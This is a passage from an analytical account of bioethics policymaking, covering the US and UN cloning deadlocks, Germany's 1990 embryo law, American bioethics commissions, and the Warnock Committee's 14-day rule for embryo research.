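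Some conservatives distorted their allies' positions. The NRLC ran advertisements aimed at two Democratic senators from North Dakota, saying that a broad coalition of environmental and women's health organisations also supported Brownback's bill. Most of the environmentalists had asked for a moratorium, which the bill did not contain. A conservative Christian commentator writing for tothesource went further and credited Norsigian with telling the June hearing that "the embryo isn't nothing". The official record contains no such remark by Norsigian, and the nearest words came from Leon Kass, a conservative bioethicist. The misquotation made Norsigian sound closer to the Catholic view of embryos than her testimony did, though she had told the House plainly that the Weldon bill went "just the right distance".

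Some progressives defended the alliance. A few years later Jennifer Lahl, who ran a bioethics network critical of cloning, interviewed two of them, the sociologist Diane Beeson and the historian Tina Stevens. Beeson knew that some people on the other side thought they were using her, but she said that she had opposed war and racism beside people who disagreed with her about abortion, and had come to admire how some anti-abortion families treated disability. But Stevens said that journalists had found it hard to believe the two women really supported abortion rights, and Beeson said that many feminists who shared their worries kept quiet for fear of harming their reputations, careers or funding.

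The left also influenced the right. In February 2003 some Southern Baptist leaders endorsed a manifesto that, according to Baptist Press, called for a ban on inheritable genetic changes, a law against genetic discrimination and a review of patents on human genes. Left-wing critics of biotechnology had campaigned on all three issues. The progressives who fared worst had signed without reading closely or had not expected others to publicise their names. A partner with a precise position and a way to correct people who misstated it would have been harder to exploit.

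### Ranking the options

The coalition held together well enough to keep research supporters from winning in the Senate, but it could not pass its own bill. In the spring of 2002, Brownback's bill had 29 cosponsors, only one of them a Democrat, Mary Landrieu of Louisiana. A rival bill from Dianne Feinstein, Arlen Specter and others would have banned only reproductive cloning. Neither side had the 60 votes out of 100 normally needed to end debate in the Senate. The House passed the full ban again in 2003, by 241 to 155, according to ProPublica's *House Vote 39*, and the Senate again did nothing.

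Both sides said they opposed cloned babies, but a ban on reproductive cloning alone failed because one side thought it worse than having no law. None of the groups ever published a full ranking of the options, so the rankings in the table below are reconstructed from their own statements. A rank of 1 is best, and an asterisk marks an inferred rank.

| Proposal | Anti-abortion groups | Left-of-centre critics | Research supporters |
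|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 3 | 4* | 2 |
| Ban on reproductive cloning only | 4 | 3* | 1 |
| Ban on both kinds | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Reproductive ban plus research moratorium | 2* | 1 | 3* |

The evidence is clearest for the anti-abortion groups. The NRLC told senators that a law allowing the creation of cloned embryos while forbidding their survival would be "far worse than no legislation at all", and that it would count any vote for such a law against them. The bishops agreed, writing in the USCCB's *Letter to Senate on the Harkin/Feinstein Cloning Bill (S. 2439)* that the only federal crime connected with cloning would then be to let a cloned human survive. Doerflinger also had a practical objection to Greenwood's bill, which would have expired after ten years and preempted (overridden) stricter state laws. A moratorium probably ranks second for these groups because nobody could make a cloned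 embryo while it lasted.

The left-of-centre critics' first choice comes from the March letter. Norsigian's support for the Weldon bill suggests they would also have accepted a full ban, and people who stood by Rifkin's statement would have ranked that ban first. Their view of a ban on reproductive cloning alone is harder to establish. The March signatories listed that ban "first and obviously" among their requests, which suggests they would have accepted it if nothing else was available. But Newman told the House that Greenwood's bill would merely soften up public opinion.

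For research supporters, the best evidence is the record of the Biotechnology Industry Organization. BIO (2001) endorsed a revised Greenwood bill the day before the House vote and backed a similar Senate bill in *Anti-Cloning Bill Deserves Support* (2003). Thomas Okarma, who testified for the industry, said a full ban would help make American biomedical research second-rate. Scientists hoped to learn from cloning how an egg reprograms an adult cell, and Okarma thought they could not learn this from any other kind of cell. A moratorium would stop the same work, at least for a time. Weiss recalled that a federal rule from the 1970s had made funding for embryo research depend on an ethics board's approval. No such board existed for most of the years that followed, so the rule worked as a ban.

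To find the zone of agreement, compare each proposal with "no law", one column at a time:

- Anti-abortion groups prefer two proposals to no law: the ban on both kinds and the moratorium package.
- Left-of-centre critics prefer all three.
- Research supporters prefer only the ban on reproductive cloning.

No proposal appears on all three lists, so the zone is empty. The anti-abortion groups and the left-of-centre critics share two proposals, which explains why they could form a coalition. The critics and the research supporters share the reproductive ban. The anti-abortion groups and the research supporters share no proposals, and each had enough support in the Senate to block the other.

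The places marked with an asterisk could be wrong, so it is worth checking whether changing them would alter the result. If the critics preferred no law to a ban on reproductive cloning alone, the zone would still be empty. The moratorium could have entered the zone if research supporters preferred a short one, followed by a settled legal right to do the work, to no law, provided that anti-abortion groups did not regard that later right as the approval they were fighting. The March letter set no end date, which gave scientists little reason to consider the offer. In July 2002, a majority of the President's Council on Bioethics, appointed by George W. Bush, recommended a similar package with a four-year limit, but it did not break the deadlock either.

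In May 2002, Senator Byron Dorgan of North Dakota introduced a bill that would have banned reproductive cloning without mentioning research, so that nobody had to vote to approve research. According to California Healthline's *Dorgan Introduces Bill Banning Reproductive Cloning, Does Not Address Therapeutic Cloning*, the NRLC objected that the wording could allow someone to implant a cloned embryo and grow it into a fetus for experiments. Dorgan called this "absurd". Better drafting might have met the stated objection, but a law that didn't mention research would still have left scientists free to create and destroy cloned embryos.

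A 2007 House vote supports the ranking. The bill would have banned implanting cloned embryos without restricting research. It failed by 204 to 213, and ProPublica's *House Vote 439* shows that Republicans opposed it by 182 to 14. Hardly any of them can have wanted to allow reproductive cloning. Some may have objected to the procedure used, which required a two-thirds majority, but the pattern is what we would expect from the NRLC's position.

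Industry money is a rival explanation for the lack of a law. The Center for Public Integrity blamed lobbying and campaign contributions for the failure of every cloning bill in the first years after Dolly, and BIO spent $1.63 million on lobbying in the first half of 2001, nearly four times as much as the NRLC. Industry money helps explain why the full ban failed in the Senate. It explains less well why the narrower ban failed, since BIO publicly supported that ban from the summer of 2001. Critics suspected that this support was tactical, because BIO had told Congress as recently as March that no new law was needed. If they were right, the industry's true first choice was no law, and there was even less room for a deal.

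### The same split at the United Nations

Fukuyama had told the House that regulation never begins at the international level, because countries need enforceable rules of their own first. France and Germany nonetheless asked the UN General Assembly in 2001 to negotiate a treaty against reproductive cloning. They left out research cloning because they expected every state to accept the narrower ban, and they hoped to finish the treaty before anyone produced a cloned child.

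The United States, Costa Rica and the Holy See, which takes part in UN debates without a vote, wanted a treaty banning both kinds of cloning. They objected to the French and German plan for much the same reason that the NRLC objected to Greenwood's bill. The United Kingdom, which had legalised research cloning in 2001, would not join a treaty that banned it. In November 2003 the Assembly's legal committee voted 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to postpone the matter. A year later there were still two rival drafts, from Costa Rica and Belgium. Italy then proposed that the Assembly give up on a treaty and adopt a non-binding declaration.

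The Assembly adopted the United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning in March 2005, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". A government that sees no conflict between research cloning and human dignity can read this as not prohibiting the research, but Britain, Belgium, France and China still voted against it, and the British government announced that research in the United Kingdom would continue. Many Muslim-majority states abstained. The declaration was not legally binding, which usually makes a text easier to support, but the two sides still could not agree on a joint statement because governments feared that opponents of the research would quote the declaration against them.

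The supporters of a full ban had won the vote, but neither they nor the supporters of a narrow ban had a treaty, even though no government in the debate had defended reproductive cloning.

### Germany's ban of 1990

Germany's own law was already stricter than the treaty it proposed. Its Embryo Protection Act, passed in 1990, makes it a crime to create a human embryo with the same genetic information as another embryo, a fetus or a person, living or dead. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The Act also forbids creating embryos for any purpose except pregnancy, so it bans research cloning in two ways. The second ban proved useful because some lawyers later argued that the first might not cover the Dolly method, since the egg contributes a little DNA of its own and the copy is not exact.

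Churches, conservatives, Greens and feminists all distrusted reproductive technology, but they played quite different roles in bringing about the Act. The Christian Democrats led the government that introduced the bill, and their coalition partners, the liberal Free Democrats, ran the justice ministry that drafted it. Ernst Benda, a Christian Democrat and former president of the Constitutional Court, had chaired an official commission on the subject in the mid-1980s. The Catholic and Protestant churches argued for protecting the embryo from fertilisation onwards, and in 1989 they published a joint declaration on the protection of life. The Christian Democrats shared this position, which had support in constitutional law because the court had ruled in 1975 that the state must protect unborn life.

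German feminists and Greens helped make genetic and reproductive technology so controversial that few politicians would defend embryo research, but they did not join a coalition behind the bill. In 1985 a large women's congress in Bonn condemned the technology as a way for doctors and industry to control women's bodies. Many Greens agreed, and the memory of Nazi eugenics gave the argument particular force. But both groups disliked a law that protected the embryo as separate from the woman, because opponents of abortion could use the same idea. Norsigian, by contrast, testified for the bill that the bishops wanted.

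The date of the Act probably mattered more than who supported it. In 1990 nobody had cloned a mammal from an adult cell or grown human embryonic stem cells. German research organisations wanted to keep some embryo research legal, but they could not cite patients waiting for a cure, and no company had invested in cloning. Opponents therefore lost little from a ban. The government also had a majority in parliament and did not need the equivalent of 60 votes in the Senate.

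After human embryonic stem cells were first isolated in 1998, German scientists had to ask for an exception to an existing law. In 2002, under a government of Social Democrats and Greens, parliament granted a small one, allowing them to import stem cells that laboratories abroad had obtained before that year. The ban on creating embryos for research survived both the change of government and the new technology. The ranking table helps to explain why. If the starting point is a ban on both kinds of cloning instead of no law, there is no proposal that the anti-abortion groups prefer to the existing law. The zone of agreement is therefore empty, as it was in Washington, but in Germany the deadlock keeps the ban in place.

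## Choosing the forum and its members: bioethics commissions in the United States

A legislature that cannot settle a moral dispute can hand it to an appointed commission, whose members do not face voters and can spend months on one question. Two such U.S. bodies handled moral disagreement differently. The National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research, which sat from 1974 to 1978, looked for rules its members could recommend together. The President's Council on Bioethics, which George W. Bush set up in 2001, tried to state each side's case fully, even if its members never agreed.

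### The National Commission

Congress created the National Commission after scandals in medical research. For forty years the US Public Health Service had observed about 400 Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Biomedical Ethics in U.S. Public Policy* (1993), a review for Congress, the Service denied them penicillin long after 1945, by which time it was clearly the best treatment. The study ended in 1972, after newspapers exposed it. Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher on the Commission's staff, later told HHS, the federal health department, that the press had also carried stories of grotesque experiments on fetuses in Scandinavia.

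In 1973, a few months after *Roe v. Wade*, the House voted 354 to 9 to stop federal funding of research on any fetus outside the womb whose heart was still beating. The Senate preferred a temporary halt, which became law in July 1974. The law suspended funding for research on living fetuses, before or after an abortion, until a new commission had made its recommendations, with an exception for research that aimed to save the fetus. Scientists therefore wanted the Commission to finish its work, and opponents knew that the research could not resume until someone had heard their objections.

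The Commission also had to identify the ethical principles behind research on human beings and propose rules for children, prisoners and people in mental institutions. The Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare chose its eleven members: five scientists, three lawyers, two ethicists and Dorothy Height, who led the National Council of Negro Women. Both ethicists had a religious background. Karen Lebacqz taught Christian ethics, and Albert Jonsen, who taught at a medical school, was also a Catholic priest. In *Albert Jonsen*, a 2004 interview with the federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), he said he assumed this was one reason he was chosen. The members sat as individuals, without a mandate from any church or humanist association, so they could change their minds without consulting anyone, but what they agreed did not bind anyone else.

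The commissioners wrote the reports themselves, which is rare on federal commissions. Jonsen remembered sitting in a hallway with a colleague and a typewriter, redrafting a passage to take back into the meeting. The law also gave their recommendations unusual weight by requiring the Secretary to accept them or publish the reasons for rejecting them.

### Research on fetuses, from hearing to regulation

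Congress gave the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects four months to report on fetal research. Its report, *Research on the Fetus* (1975), summarises what its members heard. Monsignor James McHugh, for the U.S. Catholic Conference, wanted the government to fund research on a fetus only if it served that fetus's survival or well-being. He called a woman's consent "a mockery" once she had decided on an abortion. Karen Mulhauser, for the National Abortion Rights Action League, opposed any limit on research on a fetus too young to survive outside the womb, provided the woman consented. Kay Jacobs Katz, whose daughter had died of Tay-Sachs, an inherited disease, said she had dared to become pregnant again only because doctors could now test for it before birth.

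Eight ethicists and philosophers also submitted papers. Joseph Fletcher judged actions by their results and regarded a fetus as an object whose value depended on whether its parents wanted it. Seymour Siegel, of the Jewish Theological Seminary, argued from a "bias for life" that he traced to Judaism and Christianity. Richard McCormick, a Jesuit, separated his moral view from his advice on policy. He considered most abortions immoral and thought that research connected with them profited from a wrong. But he thought public policy had to be feasible in a country that allowed abortion on a large scale. He therefore proposed permitting necessary research if it posed no discernible risk to the fetus, or caused no added pain to one already dying.

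The philosopher Richard Wasserstrom did not believe that a fetus had the same status as a child, but he opposed any research that put a fetus in the womb at substantial risk, because he thought a woman planning an abortion should remain free to change her mind. He could therefore accept much the same rule as a Catholic who rejected abortion, though for a different reason.

The Commission adopted a rule of this kind. Research that offered no medical benefit to the fetus or the woman could impose only minimal risk on a fetus in the womb, even if the woman had decided to have an abortion. The members disagreed about what equal treatment meant in practice. For example, researchers might want to give a pregnant woman a drug that would injure her fetus after two months, when she plans to have an abortion within two weeks. Some members would have forbidden this because nobody would do it to a fetus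 that was going to be born. Others thought the risk could count as minimal because the harm would not have time to occur. The Commission left such cases to a national ethics board, which had not yet been set up.

Ten of the sixteen recommendations passed without a dissenting vote. The recommendations on research before and during an abortion passed 8 to 1. The closest vote, 5 to 4, was on whether a father could veto research on a woman who planned an abortion if the research was not for her health.

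David Louisell, a law professor at Berkeley, wrote the main dissent. He wanted a flat ban on doing anything to a fetus awaiting abortion that researchers could not do to one being carried to term, and he called the national board an "escape hatch". He also feared that researchers would gain a stake in abortions taking place.

The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Protection of Human Subjects* (1975) turned most of the recommendations into a binding regulation on 8 August 1975, eight months after the commissioners had taken their oaths. The department had earlier invited public comments on its own draft rules, and it explained that because the Commission had considered all the arguments in them, it was reasonable to treat the Commission's findings as the best possible judgment. The Secretary made two notable changes to the recommendations. The regulation required a father's consent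 in many cases where the Commission would have let research go ahead unless he objected. It also allowed experiments on ways to keep very premature fetuses alive, though the Commission had opposed altering how long a dying fetus lived. With the regulation in place, the department lifted its moratorium.

### Casuistry

Toulmin and Jonsen thought the Commission had succeeded because its members used casuistry, a method of moral reasoning that starts with cases whose answers are already clear and moves to harder ones. The philosopher Tom Beauchamp, in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics*, compares it to case law, in which a judge asks how far a new dispute resembles an old one. Catholic confessors developed the method to decide how general commandments applied to individual sins.

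Material from the fetal report can illustrate casuistry. If a doctor has already drawn fluid from the womb to treat a patient, a scientist can study what is left over without adding any risk. Almost everyone would allow this. Drawing the fluid only for research adds the risk of the needle, so it needs a stronger justification. Testing an unfamiliar drug is harder to defend, because even careful animal studies may not reveal what it does to a human fetus. A casuist would ask which of these cases each new proposal most resembles. Tuskegee is at the other extreme, and Toulmin said it had given the commissioners a plainly wicked example for comparison.

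Stephen Toulmin (1982), in *Equity and Principles*, recalled that the commissioners agreed on almost everything, or came close, as long as they took one class of cases at a time. They disagreed when they tried to justify their conclusions, because "the Catholics appealed to Catholic principles, the Humanists to Humanist principles". Toulmin concluded that they were surer of their judgments about particular cases than of the theories that supposedly supported those judgments. Jonsen and Toulmin's *The Abuse of Casuistry* grew out of this experience and argues that moral understanding lies mainly in clear examples of right and wrong that even a small child can recognise.

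This fits Sunstein's idea of an incompletely theorized agreement. A study from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, calls it a type of overlapping consensus. Both descriptions can be right if Catholic and non-religious members each endorsed the same recommendations for their own moral reasons. But Toulmin did not say whom he meant by "Humanists", and the published list of members mentions no humanist association. His account is therefore better evidence about cooperation between individuals with different beliefs than about cooperation between organisations.

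### What the Belmont Report's principles did

The Commission's most famous document, the Belmont Report of 1978, looks like evidence against Toulmin because it consists largely of principles. It names three: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Respect for persons requires researchers to obtain informed consent. Beneficence requires them to weigh risks against benefits. Justice requires them to choose their subjects fairly, without relying on poor, sick or confined people merely because they are easy to recruit.

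Tom Beauchamp (2006), in *Children and Clinical Research*, says that he wrote nearly all of the Belmont Report, though the commissioners revised it many times. Throughout the writing, he had in mind a dispute over research on children that had stalled the Commission for about a year. The members could not agree on how much risk researchers could impose on a child who would gain nothing from an experiment. Some feared that a strict limit would halt research on childhood diseases. Others replied that scientists would be using children, without their consent, for the benefit of strangers.

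The Commission eventually allowed slightly more than minimal risk if the procedure resembled ones the child already knew and would probably yield important knowledge about the child's disorder. Two members dissented. One, the lawyer Robert Turtle, objected that the rule would place an extra burden on children who were already ill.

This dispute does not fit Toulmin's account well. The commissioners were discussing a specific class of cases and still could not agree for a year. Both dissenters also objected on principle, because they thought the majority had relied only on benefits to society. Beauchamp agreed that the majority had reasoned heavily in this way, but he said the Belmont principles were meant to limit such reasoning. Respect for persons and justice were meant to restrain researchers even when an experiment would help many people.

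The fetal report raises a similar problem. The commissioners agreed on the principle that a fetus awaiting abortion deserved the same protection as any other, but disagreed about how to apply it to particular experiments, which is the reverse of what Toulmin described. Casuistry did not always produce agreement either. Both Louisell and the majority compared a fetus that could not survive to a dying adult. The majority inferred that researchers must not shorten or prolong its life, while Louisell inferred that they must not experiment on it at all without consent.

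All three witnesses had a stake in the argument, since Jonsen and Toulmin wrote a book in defence of casuistry and Beauchamp co-wrote a leading textbook based on principles. But they disagree less than they seem to. Toulmin saw the members divide over the principles of whole worldviews, such as Catholicism. Beauchamp's principles are more modest rules that he thinks reasonable people of any worldview already accept. The commissioners could share these rules and many judgments about cases without sharing a view of God or human nature. Jonsen accepted much of this in *The Birth of the Belmont Report*, where he said that the commissioners believed in principles but worked as casuists.

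Principles and casuistry are both weak when someone has to decide which consideration matters more. Toulmin told HHS that the commissioners had not thought enough about how to balance their principles. Jonsen worried that unscrupulous people would invent exceptions for their own benefit, and he had expected the national ethics board to prevent this. The department closed the board in 1980, although its regulation still required one. Over the next seven years, scientists held back more than 100 grant applications for research on in vitro fertilisation because no board existed to review them.

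### The President's Council on Bioethics

Bush announced his Council in an August 2001 speech about embryonic stem cells and chose Leon Kass to chair it. Kass, a physician and philosopher, had opposed human cloning for decades. The executive order that created the Council called for a full account of competing moral positions and allowed its members to present several views instead of one. Kass welcomed this because he thought a search for consensus would encourage vague language and push aside the deepest questions, such as what cloning would do to the relationship between parents and children.

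The Council's first major report, *Human Cloning and Human Dignity*, appeared in July 2002. All 17 members who took part wanted to ban reproductive cloning. Ten also recommended a four-year moratorium on research cloning, though some would have preferred a permanent ban. The other seven wanted to allow the research under regulation. Supporters of each position wrote their own moral case, and many members added personal statements.

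The members' votes did not divide neatly by religion. Charles Krauthammer, a newspaper columnist who did not believe that an embryo was a person from conception, voted for the moratorium, while William May, a Protestant ethicist, voted for regulated research. The report explains why people held these views, which the congressional debate over cloning seldom made clear. Neither recommendation became law, and the unanimous vote against reproductive cloning did not lead to a separate ban.

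In 2004 the Council tried a narrower approach in *Reproduction and Responsibility*. Its members still disagreed about the moral status of embryos, but they jointly recommended that Congress prohibit several practices, including:

- placing a human embryo in an animal's body
- fertilising a human egg with animal sperm, or an animal egg with human sperm
- starting a pregnancy for any purpose except to produce a child
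- trying to conceive a child by any means other than joining an egg and a sperm
- buying and selling human embryos.

They also proposed a limit on embryo research between 10 and 14 days after fertilisation, close to the one Britain's Warnock Committee had recommended twenty years earlier.

The clause on conceiving a child would have banned reproductive cloning without approving or forbidding research cloning. The Council defined the offence as creating an embryo with the intent to start a pregnancy, so a scientist would break the law by making the embryo rather than by letting it live. This answered part of the objection that Catholic bishops and the NRLC had made to earlier bills, but not their objection to leaving research cloning legal.

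Congress did not pass the package, but it enacted close versions of two of its proposals. The Fetus Farming Prohibition Act of 2006 made it a crime to acquire tissue from a pregnancy started to provide that tissue, or from a human embryo grown in an animal. The Senate passed it 100 to 0 and the House 425 to 0. Hardly any researcher wanted to do these things, so legislators gave up almost nothing by banning them. Still, the vote shows that people who disagreed about embryos could pass a binding rule that did not require them to settle the disagreement.

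### What the two bodies could do

| | National Commission | President's Council |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of Congress | Executive order |
| Who chose the members | Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare | The President |
| Size | 11 | Up to 18 |
| Time for its first major report | Four months, set by law | About six months, with no deadline in law |
| Government's duty to respond | Accept the advice or publish reasons for refusing | None |
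| Result on its first subject | Federal regulation within a year | No new law |

The duty to respond probably explains part of the difference in results, since the official who would write the regulation had to answer the National Commission. The Office of Technology Assessment credited this duty for the "startling speed" of the change. But the duty had less force once the Commission had closed and could no longer complain. The department never finished its rules on research in mental institutions, although the law required a response.

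A later panel had no such protection. In 1988 advisers to the National Institutes of Health voted 17 to 4 that the government could fund transplants of tissue from aborted fetuses, with safeguards. The health secretary still extended a ban on the funding, which lasted until Bill Clinton took office in 1993. Even a large majority on a diverse panel may not change policy if the government is free to ignore it.

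The choice of members can keep a commission from doing its work. In 1985 Congress created the Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee, under a board of twelve legislators divided equally by party and chamber. The board took more than two years to appoint the committee. The senators on the board then deadlocked over a chairman along partisan and abortion lines, and the committee expired in 1989 without issuing a report. An equal balance between opposing camps can give each camp a veto, even though it may look fair.

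Leaving the choice to one politician avoids that deadlock but invites suspicion. In 2004 the Bush administration did not reappoint May or the biologist Elizabeth Blackburn, both of whom had supported regulated cloning research, and critics accused it of packing the Council. Testifying to the Council two years later, Beauchamp insisted that the National Commission had never been a political body and urged the members to avoid even the appearance of becoming one. Robert George, a conservative member, doubted that they could, because many of the people judging their work opposed the President who had appointed them.

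These differences are only part of the reason one body produced a regulation and the other did not, because their subjects also differed. The National Commission had to decide the conditions for funding research, and abortion would stay legal whatever the commission recommended. The Council had to decide whether scientists could create embryos in order to destroy them, which left less room for a compromise based on risk. The question mattered to whether the Council could agree, since much the same members split over research cloning in 2002 but agreed on narrower prohibitions in 2004.

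### Evans's criticism

In *Playing God?* (2002), the sociologist John Evans argued that commissions reach agreement partly by leaving out questions about which goals a technology should serve. In his history of the debate over human genetic engineering, theologians had asked whether people should try to redesign their own species. Later commissions took health and personal choice as the goals, and asked mainly whether a technique was safe and whether patients consented. Evans thought this suited officials, who could present their decisions as applying neutral rules, but it left religious critics with no way to raise their main objection.

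In one of his examples, leaders of national Protestant, Jewish and Catholic organisations warned President Jimmy Carter about genetic engineering in 1980 and asked who would decide what served the human good. A different federal body, the President's Commission of 1980–83, took up the subject in *Splicing Life*, which concluded that worries about "playing God" did not show that gene splicing was wrong in itself, and concentrated on its consequences and how to oversee it. The National Institutes of Health then set up a working group on gene therapy. The religious leaders received a serious official response, but it addressed a narrower question than they had asked.

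The National Commission's record partly supports Evans. The commission did not exclude religious speakers, and it heard fundamental disagreements about the fetus. But it treated medical progress as a goal that researchers would pursue within limits. Louisell complained that a historical study done for the commission was designed to prove that fetal research was indispensable, when Congress had asked the commission to look for alternatives. Jonsen later regretted that the Belmont Report had led some people to think the ethical questions were settled.

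The main reply to Evans is that a public body makes rules for people of every worldview, so it should give reasons that all of them can assess. Rawls called this public reason. A Muslim, a Catholic and an atheist can all examine evidence that an experiment will cause pain or that its subjects did not understand what they agreed to, but a commission cannot expect all three to accept an argument from Church teaching or from the atheist's view that nothing is sacred. Commissioners may hold such beliefs, but they need other reasons to justify a rule that binds everyone.

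This reply works better for rules about how to do research than for decisions about whether to pursue a technology. "Medical progress justifies some risk" is also a claim about ends, even if most people accept it. Evans later proposed that bioethicists use social science to find out which ends the public holds, instead of assuming them. That would make a commission's assumptions easier to challenge, though it would not help much if the public were divided.

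Kass's Council did debate ends. In *Beyond Therapy* (2003), it asked whether drugs and genetic technologies that improve mood, memory or children's abilities would make human lives better. The report drew on philosophy and literature as well as science and addressed concerns of both religious and secular readers, but it proposed no legislation.

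## Setting a legal limit that lasts: the 14-day rule for embryo research

Britain also asked an appointed committee for advice on embryo research, and its Parliament turned most of that advice into criminal law. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 bars anyone in the United Kingdom from keeping a human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days. Many other countries have copied the limit. It has lasted 36 years, even though religious and secular opponents never agreed on it. Scientists can now grow embryos almost to the limit, and in December 2026 an influential British ethics body proposed more than doubling it.

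### What happens around day 14

Over about five days, a fertilised egg divides into a hollow ball of cells, which then begins to implant in the womb. Most of these cells will become the placenta and membranes, and only a small disc will form the body. At about day 14 a line called the primitive streak appears on this disc. Cells move inwards along it and form three layers, which later develop into all the organs. The streak also shows which end will be the head.

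Until about day 14, the embryonic disc can split, or develop two primitive streaks, and produce identical twins. Some people conclude that no individual human being exists before then, because the embryo could still become either one or two. Opponents reply that an organism that could divide is still an organism before it divides. The embryo also has no nerve cells at this stage, so it cannot feel pain. Its neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, closes about two weeks later.

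The British Act bans research on an embryo after 14 days or once the streak appears, whichever comes first, as Sciencewise's *14-day Rule for Human Embryo Research* (2025) explains. A limit based on the streak alone would be harder to enforce. Embryos develop at different speeds, so an inspector would have to examine each one under a microscope, and experts might disagree about what they saw. Counting days requires only a record of when fertilisation took place. The Act does not count time the embryo spent in a freezer, but it treats the streak as present after 14 days, whatever the embryo looks like. A slow embryo therefore gains no extra time, and a scientist on trial could not escape conviction by arguing that the streak had not yet appeared.

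The 14-day limit first appeared in a 1979 American report, in which a national ethics board advised that research on embryos could be acceptable up to the 14th day. The board chose that day because implantation is normally complete by then, not because of the primitive streak or twinning. The US government closed the board a year later, and the limit never became American law (Matthews and Gallego Marquez, 2019, *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies*).

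### The Warnock Committee

In 1978 a British woman gave birth to the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. The technique also gave scientists human embryos to study. In July 1982 the British government appointed a committee of inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Seven of its 16 members were doctors or scientists. They came from different religious backgrounds, and none worked directly on IVF. The other members included lawyers, social workers and a theologian.

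Nearly 300 organisations and individuals working in the field submitted evidence to the committee, and members of the public sent 695 submissions. In *Ethics, Embryos, and Evidence*, Hammond-Browning (2015) examined the 97 submissions from organisations that dealt with embryo research. She found no consensus about the embryo's status and few arguments in philosophical language. The committee did not explain how it weighed the evidence and never published the submissions. When Hammond-Browning returned to the House of Commons Library in 2014, most of the library's copies had gone missing.

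The Catholic bishops opposed any research that would harm an embryo. The medical organisations accepted research but disagreed about when it should stop. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists proposed 17 days, when the nervous system begins to develop, and the British Medical Association proposed 14. The Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Physicians preferred the end of implantation, which falls at nearly the same time.

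The committee relied heavily on one of its members, the developmental biologist Anne McLaren, who taught the others embryology at their second meeting. McLaren favoured 14 days because the primitive streak is easy to see and appears before any nerve cells, and because twinning is over by then. She later said of this stage, "This is where I began being me." The committee therefore had a practical reason for the limit, one about pain and one about individuality, and a member could accept the limit for any of the three.

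Warnock asked how the law should treat embryos rather than whether an embryo is a person, because she thought philosophy could not supply a correct answer to the second question. She also saw no use in recommending a law that Parliament would never pass or nobody could enforce.

The committee reported in July 1984. All 16 members agreed that the law should give human embryos some protection, but they disagreed about how much:

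| Position | Members |
|---|---|
| Allow research for up to 14 days, including on embryos created for the purpose | 9 |
| Allow research only on embryos left over from IVF | 4 |
| Allow no research | 3 |

The three who opposed all research thought it "wrong to create something with the potential for becoming a human person" and then destroy it. One of them, the neurologist John Marshall, had earlier served on the Pope's commission on birth control. The theologian, Anthony Dyson, was one of four who would have allowed research only on leftover embryos. Thirteen members therefore accepted some research, but the committee recommended creating embryos for research by only nine to seven. Warnock thought the division was a strength, because an undivided committee would not have represented the public.

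Few of the people who wrote in about embryo research after the report were satisfied with it. The Chief Rabbi, Immanuel Jakobovits, accused the committee of "splitting the difference at some random point". Britain's main humanist association was among several groups that wanted a more flexible limit or none at all. The philosopher Richard Hare complained that the committee had not weighed the benefits and harms of each position carefully enough. Hammond-Browning describes the committee's approach as utilitarian, meaning that it judged research by its consequences. Both accounts can be right, since the committee gave weight to the benefits of research but settled on a limit most of its members could tolerate.

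The organised humanists wanted fewer restrictions than the committee proposed, and the Catholic bishops wanted more. British law did not regulate embryo research when the committee reported, so both sides might have accepted a limit. But opponents of the research had good reason to think they could win a ban.

### From a vote for a ban to the Act of 1990

In February 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 for the Unborn Children (Protection) Bill, which would have outlawed research on human embryos. Enoch Powell, a former Conservative minister then representing a Northern Irish constituency, had introduced it. Because he was not in the government, his bill got little parliamentary time, and opponents used delaying tactics until that time ran out. Without those tactics, Britain might well have had a ban five years before it had a 14-day rule.

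Scientists used the reprieve to show that they could follow rules. The Medical Research Council helped set up a voluntary licensing body, which applied the 14-day limit and required consent from egg and sperm donors. Scientists complied, and several scholars think this helped the eventual Act pass. In 1985 researchers, doctors and patients also founded a campaign called Progress, which focused less on the embryo than on infertility, miscarriage and families with inherited diseases. McLaren proposed the word "pre-embryo" for the first 14 days, but it never became a standard scientific term.

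The campaign had a success in April 1990, a few days before the main Commons vote. A London team that included Alan Handyside and Robert Winston reported the first pregnancies from embryos tested before transfer to the womb. The parents were at risk of passing on diseases that mainly affect boys, so doctors used the test to choose female embryos.

Hammond-Browning, drawing on the sociologist Michael Mulkay's history of the debate, attributes the change in Parliament to an increasingly united scientific community and an increasingly divided religious one. Catholic bishops still wanted a ban, but John Habgood, the Anglican Archbishop of York and a former physiologist, supported research in the House of Lords, so a legislator who wanted to follow Christian teaching could now find a senior cleric on either side.

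Margaret Thatcher's government favoured a law based on the Warnock report, but it drafted two versions of the central clause, one allowing research and one banning it. It let Parliament choose between them in a free vote, in which parties do not tell their members how to vote. Parliament held further free votes when it widened the permitted uses of embryos.

| Date | House and question | For research | Against research |
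|---|---|---|---|
| February 1985 | Commons: Powell's ban | 66 | 238 |
| February 1990 | Lords: whether to allow research | 234 | 80 |
| April 1990 | Commons: whether to allow research | 364 | 193 |
| December 2000 | Commons: whether to allow research on embryos for stem cell treatments | 366 | 174 |
| May 2008 | Commons: whether to ban embryos mixing human and animal material | 336 | 176 |

Between 1985 and 1990, opponents of research lost only 45 votes in the Commons, while supporters gained nearly 300. The 1987 election replaced some members, but most of the new votes probably came from members who had not voted in 1985. The scientists' campaign seems to have worked more by persuading uncommitted members to vote than by converting opponents.

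A majority of about two to one imposed the 14-day rule on a minority that continued to object. Opponents made up about 35 per cent of those voting in the Commons in 1990, 32 per cent in 2000 and 34 per cent in 2008. The questions differed, so the comparison is rough, but there is little sign of the shift Rawls hoped for, from accepting a settlement as a truce to supporting it on principle.

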